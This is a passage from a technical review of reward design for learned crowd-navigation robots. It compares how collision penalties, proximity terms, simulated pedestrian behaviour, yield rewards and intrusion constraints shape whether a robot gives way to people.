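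Smoothness penalties discourage sudden changes in movement. *DenseCAvoid* subtracts 0.1 times the robot's turning rate to stop it from swinging back and forth. This penalty is mild, since turning at one radian (57 degrees) per second lowers the reward at each step by as much as losing 4 centimetres of progress. It applies to turning but not to braking, so it slightly favours a robot that yields by slowing down, or one that holds its course without yielding, over one that yields by swerving.

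### Comparing rewards by the risk they make worthwhile

Reward weights are hard to compare directly across systems because only the ratios between the terms matter. Multiplying every term by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. SARL subtracts 0.25 for a collision and *DenseCAvoid* subtracts 20, but *DenseCAvoid*'s reward for reaching the goal is 20 times as large as SARL's.

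A more useful comparison is the collision risk that each reward makes worth taking to save one second. If *V* is the discounted value of everything the robot can still earn, *C* is the collision penalty and a collision ends the run, then under SARL's discount this risk is

$$p = \frac{0.1\,V}{V + C}$$

The risk can never exceed 10%, even with no collision penalty at all, because a robot that crashes also loses *V*.

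*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward terms: success, collision and progress. If these are +10, −20 and 2 per metre, then five metres from the goal the success bonus is worth 5.9 and the remaining progress about 7.8, which makes *V* about 13.7. SocNavGym (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for training socially aware robots, gives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Its reward also includes scaled progress and a learned discomfort score, which the table leaves out.

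| Reward | Goal | Collision | Progress per metre | Collision risk worth taking to save one second, 5 metres from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | +1 | −0.25 | none | 7.0% |
| *DenseCAvoid*, without waypoints | +20 | −20 | 2.5 | 5.2% |
| Three terms of Yao and colleagues, with the weights supposed above | +10 | −20 | 2 | 4.1% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, goal and collision only | +1 | −1 | left out | 3.7% |

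The collision penalty in *DenseCAvoid* is 80 times SARL's, but the acceptable collision risk is only about a quarter lower. Kapoor and colleagues' penalty of 1 allows less risk than either of the penalties of 20, because it is larger relative to the reward the robot can still earn.

The table uses SARL's discount for every system to isolate the effect of the reward weights. The systems' own discounts may differ, and the discount can matter as much as the collision penalty. The figures also describe the best possible policy under each reward, which training may not find.

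A robot that would never arrive without cutting through has much more to gain from doing so than one second. Its acceptable risk of collision is *V*/(*V* + *C*), ten times the figure in the table. Under SARL's reward this is 70%, which few designers would choose deliberately. The figure is so high because the reward treats a collision as a small loss and failure to arrive as a total loss.

Yao and colleagues criticise rewards in general on similar grounds. Because a reward combines everything into one score, the designer cannot ensure that the safety part stays within a chosen range, and a robot can make up for intruding on people by arriving sooner. They therefore handle intrusions through a separate cost limit.

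### What a distance penalty leaves out

The discomfort penalty depends on the size of the gap, not on who closed it. Suppose the robot has pulled over to the wall to let people through, and a man passes 10 centimetres away. Under SARL's published formula, the robot loses 0.05 per time step, just as it would if it had passed him at that distance. If he stops there for a second, the robot loses 0.20, more than three times what it loses from the one-second wait itself when the goal is five seconds away.

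A penalty for being close to people, meant to make the robot considerate, can make it less willing to wait. When people keep walking close by, a robot that stands still to let them pass keeps collecting penalties, and it may lose less reward by cutting across somebody's path to reach open space.

Slowing down can also increase a robot's penalty for being close to people. A robot that passes a standing person at half speed spends twice as long within 20 centimetres of them and so receives about twice the penalty, although most people would probably prefer the slower pass.

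Thiyagarajan and Martin propose basing the collision-avoidance term on relative velocity instead of distance. This distinguishes a robot and a person who are approaching each other from a pair moving apart. It would still not show who is responsible, because the relative velocity is the same when a robot drives at a standing person as when the person walks at a standing robot. A designer could penalise only the robot's speed towards the person. A robot that had stopped to yield would then receive no penalty, however close people came.

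The distance at which the penalty starts also matters. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* trains robots with SARL's threshold of 20 centimetres but counts any approach within 50 centimetres as discomfort when it evaluates them. A robot can therefore pass people at a distance of 20 to 50 centimetres without penalty during training and then score badly for it in the evaluation.

Kapoor and colleagues object more broadly that the discomfort term in DS-RNN ignores which way people are facing and whether they are interacting. Their SocNavGym replaces the handwritten formula with a neural network that rates how socially acceptable the robot's behaviour is at each step. They hypothesise that a robot trained on these ratings will behave better than one trained on a simple formula. The robot can learn only as much about manners as the ratings capture.

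SARL's reward formula doesn't account for interactions between people, so its simulated robot gets no extra penalty for passing between two friends who are talking as they walk. The robot is 60 centimetres wide. If the friends are a metre apart, it fits between them with 20 centimetres on either side and receives no penalty. If they are 80 centimetres apart, it has 10 centimetres on either side and receives the same penalty as for passing one person at that distance, because the formula uses only the distance to the nearest person.

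Whether the robot then goes between the friends depends on which version of the penalty it trained with. Suppose it is five seconds from its goal, going round them would take an extra second, and going between them would take two time steps. Under the printed formula, the robot loses 0.10 in reward by going between them and 0.059 by going round, so it goes round. Under the version in *RelationalGraphLearning*, it loses only 0.025 by going between them, so it takes that route.

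Some researchers have added a penalty for splitting groups. One simple form applies whenever the robot enters the smallest convex outline containing all the members of a group. For the friends with a metre between them, this penalty would have to exceed 0.03 per step to make the robot go round when it is five seconds from its goal, and 0.045 when it is one second away. The simulator must also contain groups, and the robot must be able to tell who belongs together. Most research on crowd navigation treats pedestrians as independent individuals, although most walk with others.

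### Experiments that change one term at a time

Few researchers have changed one reward term alone, and the experiments described here did not measure who gave way. The waiting times and risks above are therefore predictions calculated from the formulas, and none of these studies compared them with how long a trained robot actually waits.

*Collision-Free Robot Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2024) has one of the clearer comparisons of reward terms. Its learned policy sets reference points, which a conventional controller turns into smooth motion. The reward includes terms that penalise changes to the reference points and the error between those points and the controller's final ones. The researchers trained versions with both penalties, each one alone and neither, then tested every version in 1,000 scenarios at each of three stages.

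Removing the penalty for changes raised the robot's total acceleration at one stage by about 4%, from 26,475 to 27,601, and changed its success rate only slightly. The penalty for errors had a larger effect on success. Both penalties concern how smoothly the policy and the controller work together, so we can learn little from these results about how the robot treats people.

The dense-crowd tests by Zhang and colleagues are more relevant because they included a version of the system without the closeness reward. Safe success fell by 7 points in that version, but it could have fallen because the robot collided more or because it failed to arrive more often, so the drop doesn't show whether the robot had become more assertive or more hesitant.

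Kwiatkowski (2022) varied the collision penalty and found the best results near −0.05. Weaker and stronger penalties both did worse, possibly because a weak penalty allows too many collisions and a strong one makes agents hang back. A robot designer could not simply copy this value, since the study trained simulated pedestrians, not robots, and the best value presumably depends on the other terms in the reward.

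SARL's published results don't isolate the effect of the discomfort penalty. Chen and colleagues trained policies with and without the penalty, but they also changed how the simulated people behaved: people ignored the robot in the runs without the penalty and avoided the robot in the runs with it. SARL's average time was 10.55 seconds without the penalty and 10.58 with it, while LSTM-RL's fell from 11.82 seconds to 11.29 with it. The robot may have regained any time it lost by keeping its distance, because people moved out of its way.

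## How simulated pedestrians teach a robot to expect people to step aside

Two robots trained with the same reward can still differ in whether they give way, because what they learn also depends on how the simulated people behave. In some simulators, people avoid the robot just as they avoid one another. Researchers call this the visible setting, because the simulated people can see the robot. In the invisible setting, people avoid one another but walk as if the robot were not there. The robot's sensors work the same way in both settings.

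### What each crowd teaches

In the corridor example, the robot is five seconds from its goal and training under SARL's reward. In the visible setting, the woman slows down or swerves when the robot holds its course. The robot receives no penalty as long as she leaves a gap of at least 20 centimetres, and it then earns 11% more reward by holding its course than by waiting a second for her. It tries both during training, and over thousands of runs its value estimates come to favour holding its course.

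In the invisible setting, the simulated pedestrian can't detect the robot and keeps walking. If the robot drives on, they collide, so it learns to slow down or pass behind her.

Many crowds lie between these extremes. At this distance from its goal, the robot gains by driving on to save a second only if the risk of a collision is below 7%. If it cannot tell who will give way, more than 93% of people must do so for driving on to be worthwhile. A simulated crowd in which everybody gives way meets this condition. A real crowd might not, and training in the visible setting does not prepare the robot for that.

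If the robot does none of the avoiding, the walkers do nearly all of it, provided they have enough time and room. This happens even though ORCA splits the avoiding evenly, so that each walker plans to do only half, because walkers recalculate at every time step. If the robot does nothing, half of the necessary change is still missing after the first step, and the walker makes up half of what remains at each later step. In a simple encounter between two parties, the walker has made 94% of the change after four steps, which is one second in SARL's simulator.

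In the invisible setting, simulated pedestrians do not react to the robot, so it cannot learn that people walking abreast may move apart as it approaches. It learns only to go round people or wait for them.

### From a test condition to a training method

Chen and colleagues used both settings in 2018. They considered the visible one more realistic, and used the invisible one to test how well a robot could reason about people's movements without influencing them. The effect of the setting is clearest for the robot steered by ORCA, because it follows a fixed rule and learns nothing. It collided in 57% of 500 runs among people who ignored it and never collided among people who reacted, although it also had an extra margin of 10 centimetres in the second test. ORCA assumes that others will make half of the movement needed to avoid a collision, so the robot ran into people when they didn't.

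The learned policies varied more. CADRL collided in 22% of runs in the invisible setting and 3% in the visible one, while SARL had no collisions in the invisible setting and collided in 1% of runs in the visible one. These figures cannot establish whether SARL learned to rely on people stepping aside, because Chen and colleagues did not test policies trained in one setting in the other. They also used a different reward in each setting.

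By 2022 the invisible setting, in which simulated people ignore the robot, had become a way to shape the robot's behaviour. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) used it in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* so that their robot would not learn an "extremely aggressive policy" of forcing everyone to yield. They did not train a second robot among people who reacted to it to check whether it would learn such a policy.

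### Training in one crowd and testing in the other

Yao and colleagues later ran this comparison. Their simulator puts 20 people and a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second in a 12-by-12-metre square. In each setting, they trained three models that differed only in their random seeds (the numbers that start the simulator's random choices). They then tested every model in both settings, with 250 runs for each of five test seeds. Each collision rate below comes from 3,750 runs.

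| | Tested with people who react | Tested with people who ignore the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with people who react | 0.93% | 49.5% |
| Trained with people who ignore the robot | 0.08% | 2.9% |

The robots that had trained among people who reacted to them did well as long as people kept reacting. When people stopped reacting, nearly half the runs ended in a collision. Robots that had learned to do all the avoiding themselves collided in 2.9% of runs in the same crowd, so it was possible to cross it safely.

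These models also trained under a limit on how far they could intrude into people's space, but they still relied on people stepping aside. This is probably because a crowd that moves aside keeps its distance from the robot, which helps the robot stay within the limit however it drives.

Yao and colleagues were surprised that the robots trained among people who ignored them did better even in the visible setting, where robots and people avoid each other and either can make up for the other's mistakes. These robots had about 3 collisions, compared with 35 for those trained among people who reacted to them. The three models trained with reacting people differed a good deal from one another, so this difference is much less certain than the one in the other column.

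The 49.5% collision rate is the share of runs with at least one collision. The robot meets several people in each run, so it need not have pushed ahead in half of its encounters. If each run contained five conflicts, a 13% chance of collision in each would produce about the same figure. By the same arithmetic, if only one person in ten ignored the robot, about 6% of runs would end in a collision. That is still twice the other robots' collision rate in a crowd where nobody reacts.

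Some of the collisions may also have been due more to unfamiliar situations than to assertiveness. In a crowd that always reacts, the robot seldom sees anyone walk straight at it from a metre away, so its value estimates for that situation may be poor. Zhang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs alone could make a policy fail in most runs. The robots trained in the invisible setting also faced an unfamiliar situation when people began to avoid them, but this made their task easier.

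Neither simulated crowd closely resembles a real one. In a shopping mall, some people ignore a robot and others make way for it, and those who react may stop suddenly or step to the wrong side. The test shows that a robot can come to depend on people avoiding it, and that an ordinary test among pedestrians who react will not reveal this dependence. The test cannot predict how often such a robot would hit someone in a real building.

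### Crowds that rush, keep their distance or walk in groups

Yao and colleagues also tested robots trained in the invisible setting in three crowds that moved differently from the training crowd. In the first, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. In the second, everyone followed the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, people walked in tight groups. The table gives the share of runs with a collision. The full system receives estimates of how uncertain its forecasts are, and trains under the limit on intrusion. The plain version has the same network without the uncertainty estimates or the limit. CrowdNav++ is Liu and colleagues' system.

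| Crowd | Full system | Plain version | CrowdNav++ | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.9% | 7.3% | 13.8% | 27.5% |
| One in five rushing | 12.8% | 25.8% | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| Social-force walkers | 1.0% | 4.3% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Groups | 5.7% | 28.9% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

The full system did worst among rushing people, where its collision rate more than quadrupled. It was also in the way more often, with an intrusion time ratio of 6.8%, compared with 2.7% in the training crowd. The higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the robot drove less considerately, because intrusions are measured over a fixed number of future time steps. Someone walking at 2 metres per second covers more floor in that time, so the same movement by the robot is more likely to count as an intrusion.

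The robots had an easier time among social-force walkers than among the ORCA walkers they had trained with. Yao and colleagues found that ORCA walkers turned more sharply and passed closer to one another than social-force walkers did. A robot that had learned to cope with abrupt turns and narrow gaps therefore had less difficulty among the smoother social-force walkers. As with the visible and invisible settings, the policy carried over well from the harder crowd to the easier one. A robot trained among social-force walkers might not do as well among ORCA walkers.

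Groups affected some systems much more than others. The plain version's collision rate quadrupled, while the full system's doubled. The three CrowdNav++ models differed only in their random seeds, yet their collision rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point in the training crowd. Models that perform similarly in the crowd they trained with can thus perform quite differently in another, so a developer who trains and tests only one model could happen to get an unusually good or bad one.

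These tests varied how fast pedestrians walked, how they turned and whom they walked with. None of the pedestrians made way for the robot, so the results provide little evidence about how learned assertiveness or deference transfers to crowds that step aside more or less readily.

### Counting the delay to pedestrians

A collision rate does not measure how much people had to move aside for the robot. Suppose two robots each cross paths with a hundred people who all react to them, and one robot always yields while the other never does. Neither collides with anyone and both always arrive, but the second is faster, so it scores better on the usual measures even though people had to get out of its way. The robots that Yao and colleagues trained in the visible setting reached their goals in 99% of runs there, but that figure did not indicate what would happen when people stopped moving aside.

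In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a robot delays pedestrians, which such tests leave out. They simulated each episode with and without the robot, with the same people starting in the same places, and took the difference in a pedestrian's travel time as the delay that the robot caused. They did this for three robot controllers, in settings such as pavements, crossings and bottlenecks between 1.8 and 4.2 metres wide.

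All three controllers are hand-written rules. The reactive one adjusts only when a conflict is imminent. The early-yielding one looks for conflicts up to 4.5 seconds ahead, pulls over to a clear spot and waits for the pedestrian to cross. The third uses ORCA. The table covers all 7,488 runs with a robot.

| Controller | Runs completed | Runs with a pedestrian collision | Average delay per pedestrian | Average delay of the worst-affected tenth |
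|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 90.3% | 2.6% | 1.25 seconds | 5.13 seconds |
| Early yielding | 81.5% | 5.4% | 1.06 seconds | 4.42 seconds |
| ORCA | 87.8% | 2.1% | 0.65 seconds | 2.80 seconds |

The robot designed to give way delayed people more than ORCA, which shared the avoiding with them, and it collided with people more than twice as often. It also ran out of time most often, in 13% of runs. A robot that pulls over still takes up space, and a pavement 1.8 metres wide may have nowhere for it to wait out of people's way. The reactive robot completed the most runs and arrived soonest, so it would have ranked first on the robot's own performance alone, but it caused the longest delays to people. ORCA drove into walls or obstacles in 7% of runs.

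Tan and colleagues then changed only the pedestrians. Each simulated person has a preferred speed, a reaction time, a tendency to yield and a willingness to accept small gaps, among other traits. A person reacts only after the robot has come within sensing range and their reaction time, between 0.15 and 1.2 seconds, has passed. If their paths conflict, a person with a strong tendency to yield slows down as the robot approaches, then steers round it when it is closer. A person who is fully willing to accept small gaps accepts about two thirds of their usual clearance.

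To set the pedestrians' traits, the researchers gave the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash 600 invented personal profiles and asked it what each person would do on meeting a robot. They then used fixed formulas to turn the answers into speeds, distances and probabilities. In the main test, they took 202 of these people, all under moderate time pressure or less, and gave them all a deadline.

This one change often altered which controller performed better. Tan and colleagues compared the controllers in pairs, with the same layout, density and robot speed. The change reversed their order by robot travel time in 8.6% of comparisons, and by average pedestrian delay in 22.4%. Under deadline pressure, the reactive and ORCA robots delayed people less than before. The early-yielding robot delayed them more, perhaps because people in a hurry reached it while it was still moving out of their way.

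The size of the effect depends heavily on how the simulated people move. On a smaller set of scenes without obstacles, average delay reversed the order in 10.5% of comparisons when ORCA steered the pedestrians, and in 35.2% when a different walking model did. The robot's travel time reversed it in only about 3% under either model. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any one percentage. Tan and colleagues also did not calibrate the simulated pedestrians against real encounters, so the results do not show how deadlines affect real people.

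The three controllers are fixed, so the crowd could affect only their scores. When a robot learns its policy, the crowd can also affect how it drives. A team that trains and tests its robot among the same obliging pedestrians may therefore produce an assertive robot and be unable to tell, unless the team measures how much the robot delays pedestrians or tests it in a less obliging crowd.

### Which crowd to train with

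Researchers who train with an invisible robot argue that robots must handle pedestrians who aren't paying attention. Yao and colleagues point out that some people look at their phones while walking and will not notice a robot. Their cross-test strongly supports the claim that a robot can cope with such people if it never counts on anyone's cooperation. When they put a policy trained this way on a real robot, it began to slow down about a second after detecting somebody on a crossing path. This is the behaviour they hoped for, but they describe only one such encounter.

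People react to robots, for instance by making room, but a robot trained in the invisible setting never experiences this and may wait or detour unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues, who chose this setting, concede that its central assumption is false and that future work should include how robots and people influence each other. Trautman's argument about freezing leads to the same worry.

The cross-test doesn't show how serious this is, because Yao and colleagues report only success and collision rates, not travel times or path lengths. An overcautious robot that took long detours around everybody would have scored perfectly. Their simulator also had only about one person per 7 square metres, far fewer than the Caltech cafeteria at its busiest, so there was usually a way round. The safety advantage of invisible training is therefore well documented, at least in simulation, but its drawbacks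 in dense crowds are largely unmeasured.

*HEIGHT* (2024), a system for spaces with both crowds and obstacles, trains a robot among simulated people, 80% of whom ignore it and 20% of whom react to it. Those who ignore the robot are meant to keep it from learning to force everyone aside, and those who react are meant to keep some resemblance to real crowds. In tests with five to nine people, the same range as in training, the robot collided with someone in 9% of runs. The rate was 2% with up to four people and 19% with ten to fourteen, so the policy carried over better to sparser crowds than to denser ones. The simulated people walked at only about half a metre per second, to suit a slow robot, so the tests don't show how it would cope with people walking at an ordinary pace.

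*HEIGHT* tests no other mix, but a calculation with SARL's reward suggests why the share of people who react matters. Under that reward, pushing ahead to save one second is worthwhile only if at least 93% of people give way, so a robot would learn to wait even in a crowd where half of them react. A robot that would otherwise never arrive has more to gain. If it is five seconds from its goal, pushing ahead is worthwhile once 30% of people give way. A share of 20% is below that threshold and half is well above it, so a robot trained in the half-and-half crowd could learn to wait in most encounters but force its way through when stuck. *HEIGHT* uses different reward weights, which would move both thresholds. Its network also keeps a memory of earlier time steps, so the robot might learn to recognise people who have already begun to step aside, and push ahead only with them.

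## Ways to make a learned policy yield more or less

A robot trained among people who ignore it has to do all the avoiding. Designers can also more directly change how readily it gives way by rewarding it for stopping, limiting how far it intrudes on people, penalising it for entering space that people are about to walk through, teaching it which side to pass on, or letting it ask people to move. Most of these choices take effect only during training, though an operator can adjust some policies afterwards.

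### Rewarding the robot for stopping

Researchers usually leave yielding to emerge from the general rewards for progress and safety. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, reward it directly. Their robot has a laser scanner at ankle height, so it detects people as pairs of moving legs. The reward defines a yield zone in front of the robot, a 90-degree sector with a radius of 1.5 metres. When somebody is in the zone, the urgency of yielding is

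$$u = \frac{1.5 - d}{1.5}$$

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person there. At each time step of 0.15 seconds the robot then receives

$$r_{\text{yield}} = \begin{cases} 0.1\,u & \text{if } v \le 0.1 \\ -0.1\,u\,v & \text{if } v > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

where *v* is its speed in metres per second. With someone 0.75 metres ahead, stopping earns 0.05 per step and driving on at 1 metre per second costs 0.05.

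The collision penalty depends on whether the robot had a chance to yield. The robot loses 50 if it was moving faster than 0.1 metres per second and the person was in the yield zone, and 3.5 for any other contact, such as when someone walks into it after it has stopped. Ordinary distance penalties don't make this distinction. But the robot also loses 9 if it runs out of time, so a hopelessly stuck robot loses less if somebody bumps into it and ends the run than if it waits for the time limit.

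The zone is also too narrow for some crossings. If a robot and a person are on paths that cross at right angles and will reach the crossing at the same time, the person stays at the same angle from the robot's heading all the way. In the corridor example, where both move at 1 metre per second, that angle is 45 degrees, which puts the woman exactly on the edge of the zone. If she walks at 1.3 metres per second, it is 52 degrees. The robot then gains nothing by stopping for her, and the penalty for hitting her is 3.5 instead of 50, although it also loses the reward for reaching its goal.

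A reward for stopping could also encourage a robot to loiter. If a person is standing still 0.75 metres ahead, the stopped robot gains 0.03 per step (0.20 per second) after a fixed penalty of 0.02 per step, for as long as the person stays. Over the time limit of 500 steps (75 seconds), that adds up to 15, or 6 after the penalty for running out of time. The better policies earned 18 to 20 per run in training, so reaching the goal still earns more than waiting out the time limit. Without a discount on later rewards, however, the robot would do best to stand in front of the person for most of the available time and then drive to its goal.

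Discounting later rewards removes most of this incentive to loiter. If each step of delay reduces their value by 1%, a common setting, then a robot that postpones 18 points loses 0.18 per step, six times what it gains by standing there. Loitering would increase its discounted return only when it had less than 3 points left to earn.

All this is calculated from the published weights, and the experiments show no sign of such loitering. The best policy ran out of time in 0.7% of test runs. However, people were walking in all six test layouts and standing groups appeared only in training, so the tests hardly covered this case.

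Vaglio and colleagues trained their network under this reward with three standard learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TQC. People ignored the robot during training but reacted to it in the tests. The yielding score in the table covers only the time steps when somebody was in the yield zone. It is the share of those steps in which the robot moved at 0.1 metres per second or less. Active collisions include those with walls and obstacles.

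| Method | Yielding score | Success | Active collisions | Timeouts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield reward, PPO | 32.4% | 95.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 13.7 s |
| Yield reward, SAC | 14.8% | 88.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 13.6 s |
| Yield reward, TQC | 5.2% | 82.8% | 14.6% | 1.6% | 15.5 s |
| Yield reward, PPO, trained with people as discs | 2.9% | 73.1% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 12.3 s |
| TAGD, an earlier learned system | 63.0% | 88.2% | 7.3% | 3.1% | 17.9 s |
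| Dynamic window approach | 64.5% | 77.7% | 0.9% | 20.1% | 22.3 s |

The same reward produced a robot that stopped for people a third of the time and one that hardly ever did, depending only on the learning algorithm. A designer therefore cannot predict from the reward weights alone how much a robot will yield. The experiments also do not show how much the yield reward contributed, because they include no version without it.

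The dynamic window approach has the highest yielding score, although it has no learned reward. It also ran out of time in a fifth of its runs, and Vaglio and colleagues attribute part of its score to freezing, since a robot that freezes near people counts as yielding at every step. Freezing explains TAGD's score less well, because TAGD timed out in only 3.1% of runs. TAGD yielded about twice as often as the best policy trained with the yield reward, but it took four seconds longer on average and had more active collisions, so stopping more readily did not make it safer.

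The score can also overstate yielding at low speeds. The PPO policy scored highest, near 40%, when its top speed was 0.2 metres per second. At that setting, a robot driving towards someone at half its top speed counts as yielding.

One version of the policy was trained in a simulator where the scanner detected each person as a disc instead of two legs. Vaglio and colleagues conclude that this version had learned to pass through crowds quickly. It may equally have failed to recognise legs as people, because it first encountered them in the tests.

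The PPO policy then drove a TurtleBot 4, without further training, between waypoints indoors among five or six walking participants. The robot mostly steered around people in advance and stopped only when someone's path left it no room to pass. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no count of runs, stops or failures.

Designers can also make waiting less attractive. The reward that Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, designed for a commercial service robot deducts 50 for running out of time, the same as for hitting someone, and adds a small bonus for driving forward. The robot timed out in fewer than 0.5% of simulated runs, but its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% in a crowd of five to 17.4% in a crowd of ten. Malmir and colleagues think the same incentives probably caused both results, and recommend constraining collisions explicitly instead of weighting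 them in the reward.

### Limiting intrusion with a constraint

When the penalty for intruding on people's space is a fixed weight in the reward, the designer finds out how much the robot intrudes only after training. Constrained training lets the designer set the acceptable amount of intrusion directly, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training to keep the robot within that limit.

In the system by Yao and colleagues, the robot intrudes when it comes within 25 centimetres of a person or enters a circle around either of that person's next two predicted positions. The cost at each step is the depth of the deepest intrusion in metres, multiplied by 2.5. A cost limit of 0.4 therefore allows intrusions totalling 16 centimetres in an average run, for example 4 centimetres in each of four steps.

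The price of intrusion is a number λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. During training, the robot judges each action by

$$A = \frac{A_{\text{reward}} - \lambda\, A_{\text{cost}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

where *A*<sub>reward</sub> is how much more reward the action brought than the robot expected, and *A*<sub>cost</sub> how much more cost. After each batch of runs, the price changes in proportion to the difference between the average cost per run and the limit:

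$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - C_{\text{limit}})$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose that cutting in front of someone brings 0.3 more reward than expected and 0.2 more cost. With a weight of 1 on cost, *A* is 0.05, so the robot becomes more likely to cut in. If it then exceeds its limit, the weight rises. With a weight of 2, *A* is −0.03, and the robot learns to hold back. The weight falls again if the robot intrudes less than the limit allows, so the robot tends to intrude about as much as it is allowed to.

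The circles around forecast positions grow when the forecasts are wrong. At the slowest of the three adjustment rates, the estimated error grows by 4.5 centimetres each time a person ends up further from the forecast than estimated, and otherwise shrinks by half a centimetre. The estimate settles at a level that covers about nine in ten of the actual errors, so the robot leaves more room for people who walk erratically. Trautman and Patel's planner instead treated a person whose path was hard to predict as more willing to make way.

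To see how the limit affects behaviour, Yao and colleagues trained one policy at each of five limits and tested each in 1,250 runs.

| Cost limit | Average time | Average path | Intrusion time ratio | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18.5 s | 25.2 m | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.6 | 16.2 s | 23.0 m | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 13.6 s | 20.3 m | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| 1.0 | 13.5 s | 20.2 m | 6.6% | 5.7% |
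| 1.2 | 13.0 s | 19.5 m | 7.3% | 6.2% |

Each increase in the limit made the robot faster and more intrusive. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 saved 2.4 seconds and added only three collisions in 1,250 runs, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 saved another 2.6 seconds but added thirty. Beyond 0.8 the robot intruded more and gained little time. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still succeeds, but on these figures 0.6 seems a better choice if the operator cares about speed at all.

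Because there is only one policy per limit, some of these differences may be due to chance. Across three models of the full system that differed only in random seed, the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points for collision rate and 0.9 seconds for time. The difference in collision rate between limits of 0.4 and 0.6 is well within that range, but the jump at 0.8 is not.

A limit of 1.2 barely restrains the robot. A version given the same uncertainty estimates but no limit took 13.4 seconds, had an intrusion time ratio of 8.8%, and collided in 5.9% of runs.

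The robot seems to have given way mainly by taking detours. Between the loosest and the tightest limit, its path grew by 5.8 metres and its time by 5.5 seconds, which is about how long the extra distance would take at its top speed of 1 metre per second. The path lengths look too high, though, since travelling 25.2 metres in 18.5 seconds would exceed that speed. In a narrow corridor with no room for a detour, a robot under the same limit would have to wait or fail.

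The limit also applies to the average across runs, so the robot can stay within it by behaving well in most runs and badly in a few. Only the deepest intrusion counts at each step, so crowding five people counts no more than crowding one. The penalty is used only during training, so nothing keeps the robot within its limit in an unfamiliar crowd, such as the one in which some people rushed.

### Penalising the robot for getting in people's way

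Liu and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2022, putting a penalty for entering people's forecast paths into the reward itself. If the robot is where a person is likely to be *k* steps later, it loses

$$\frac{20}{2^k}$$

The robot's reward falls by 10 if it blocks a position that somebody is expected to reach in one step, by 5 if they are expected there in two steps, and by 0.6 if in five. Each metre of progress earns 2 and reaching the goal earns 10, so blocking someone's next step cancels the reward for arriving. If the robot is in several people's way, only the largest penalty applies.

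An ordinary distance penalty is the same in front of a person as behind them, but a penalty for overlapping forecast positions favours passing behind, because those positions lie ahead of the walker. Suppose the woman in the corridor walks at 1 metre per second, the simulator takes four steps per second, and she and the robot touch when their centres are 60 centimetres apart. If the robot crosses 1 metre in front of her, it overlaps with where she will be in two steps and loses 5, whereas it loses nothing if it crosses 1 metre behind her.

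As the opening section reported, forecasts and this penalty together cut intrusions sharply in Liu and colleagues' own simulations. In later tests by Yao and colleagues, Liu's system had an intrusion time ratio of 6.6%, compared with 10.6% for a plain version of Yao's system with no such penalty in its reward. But Liu's system collided in nearly twice as many runs. The two systems may differ in other details of training, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, but it does show that a robot can spend less time in people's paths and still collide more often.

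Yao and colleagues describe a run in which Liu and colleagues' robot headed straight for its goal until people had gradually surrounded it and a collision was almost inevitable. Their own robot left the crowd at the start of the same run. A robot that forecasts only a few steps ahead cannot predict that it will be surrounded in this way.

The penalty also treats the forecast as fixed, even when the person would gladly have moved over by 10 centimetres. Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, asked instead how much the robot changes what the person does. Their system predicts a person's path twice, once assuming that the robot stops where it is to give way, and once assuming that it carries out its planned movement. The cost is the average squared distance between the two:

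$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \hat{h}_i^{\,\text{stop}} - \hat{h}_i \right\rVert^2$$

where the two terms inside are the person's predicted positions at step *i*. The comparison is between positions at the same moment, so it registers someone who slows down as well as someone who swerves. If the woman slows and ends up half a metre behind where she would have been, that step contributes 0.25. If she shifts sideways by 10 centimetres, it contributes 0.01. The robot can therefore ask for small adjustments almost free of charge, but not large ones.

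This cost comes closer than any other control in this section to penalising assertive behaviour itself. Its main weakness is that it uses a stationary robot as the baseline. If a robot has parked in a doorway, staying there adds nothing to the cost, because people would have to squeeze past a stationary robot anyway. Hirose and colleagues chose this baseline for simplicity and note that the comparison could instead be with having no robot present. The system also considers only the nearest walking person. A separate term penalises the robot for entering people's personal space.

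The cost is only as accurate as the predictions used to calculate it. To learn how people react to a robot, Hirose and colleagues sent one through five office environments over four months, collecting more than 75 hours of recordings and 4,000 encounters. They trained that robot to approach people, because a considerate one would have had too few encounters. The office workers probably got used to it, so their reactions may not be typical of people who meet a robot for the first time.

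Hirose and colleagues adjusted the policy directly to lower the predicted cost on the recorded data, without using reinforcement learning. The same difference between two predicted paths could in principle be a penalty in a reward, but the simulated people would then have to react realistically to robots.

### Teaching the robot which side to pass on

Two people who meet head-on can avoid each other without either waiting if they pick compatible sides. In 2017, Chen and colleagues built passing rules into SA-CADRL, the successor to CADRL. *A review of mobile robot motion planning methods* (2021) summarises the rules as passing oncoming people on the right and overtaking on the left. The reward penalises choosing the wrong side. According to *Analysis of Social Robotic Navigation approaches* (2020), this is only a small bias, on top of a reward for saving time and an assumption that both parties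 will do some of the avoiding.

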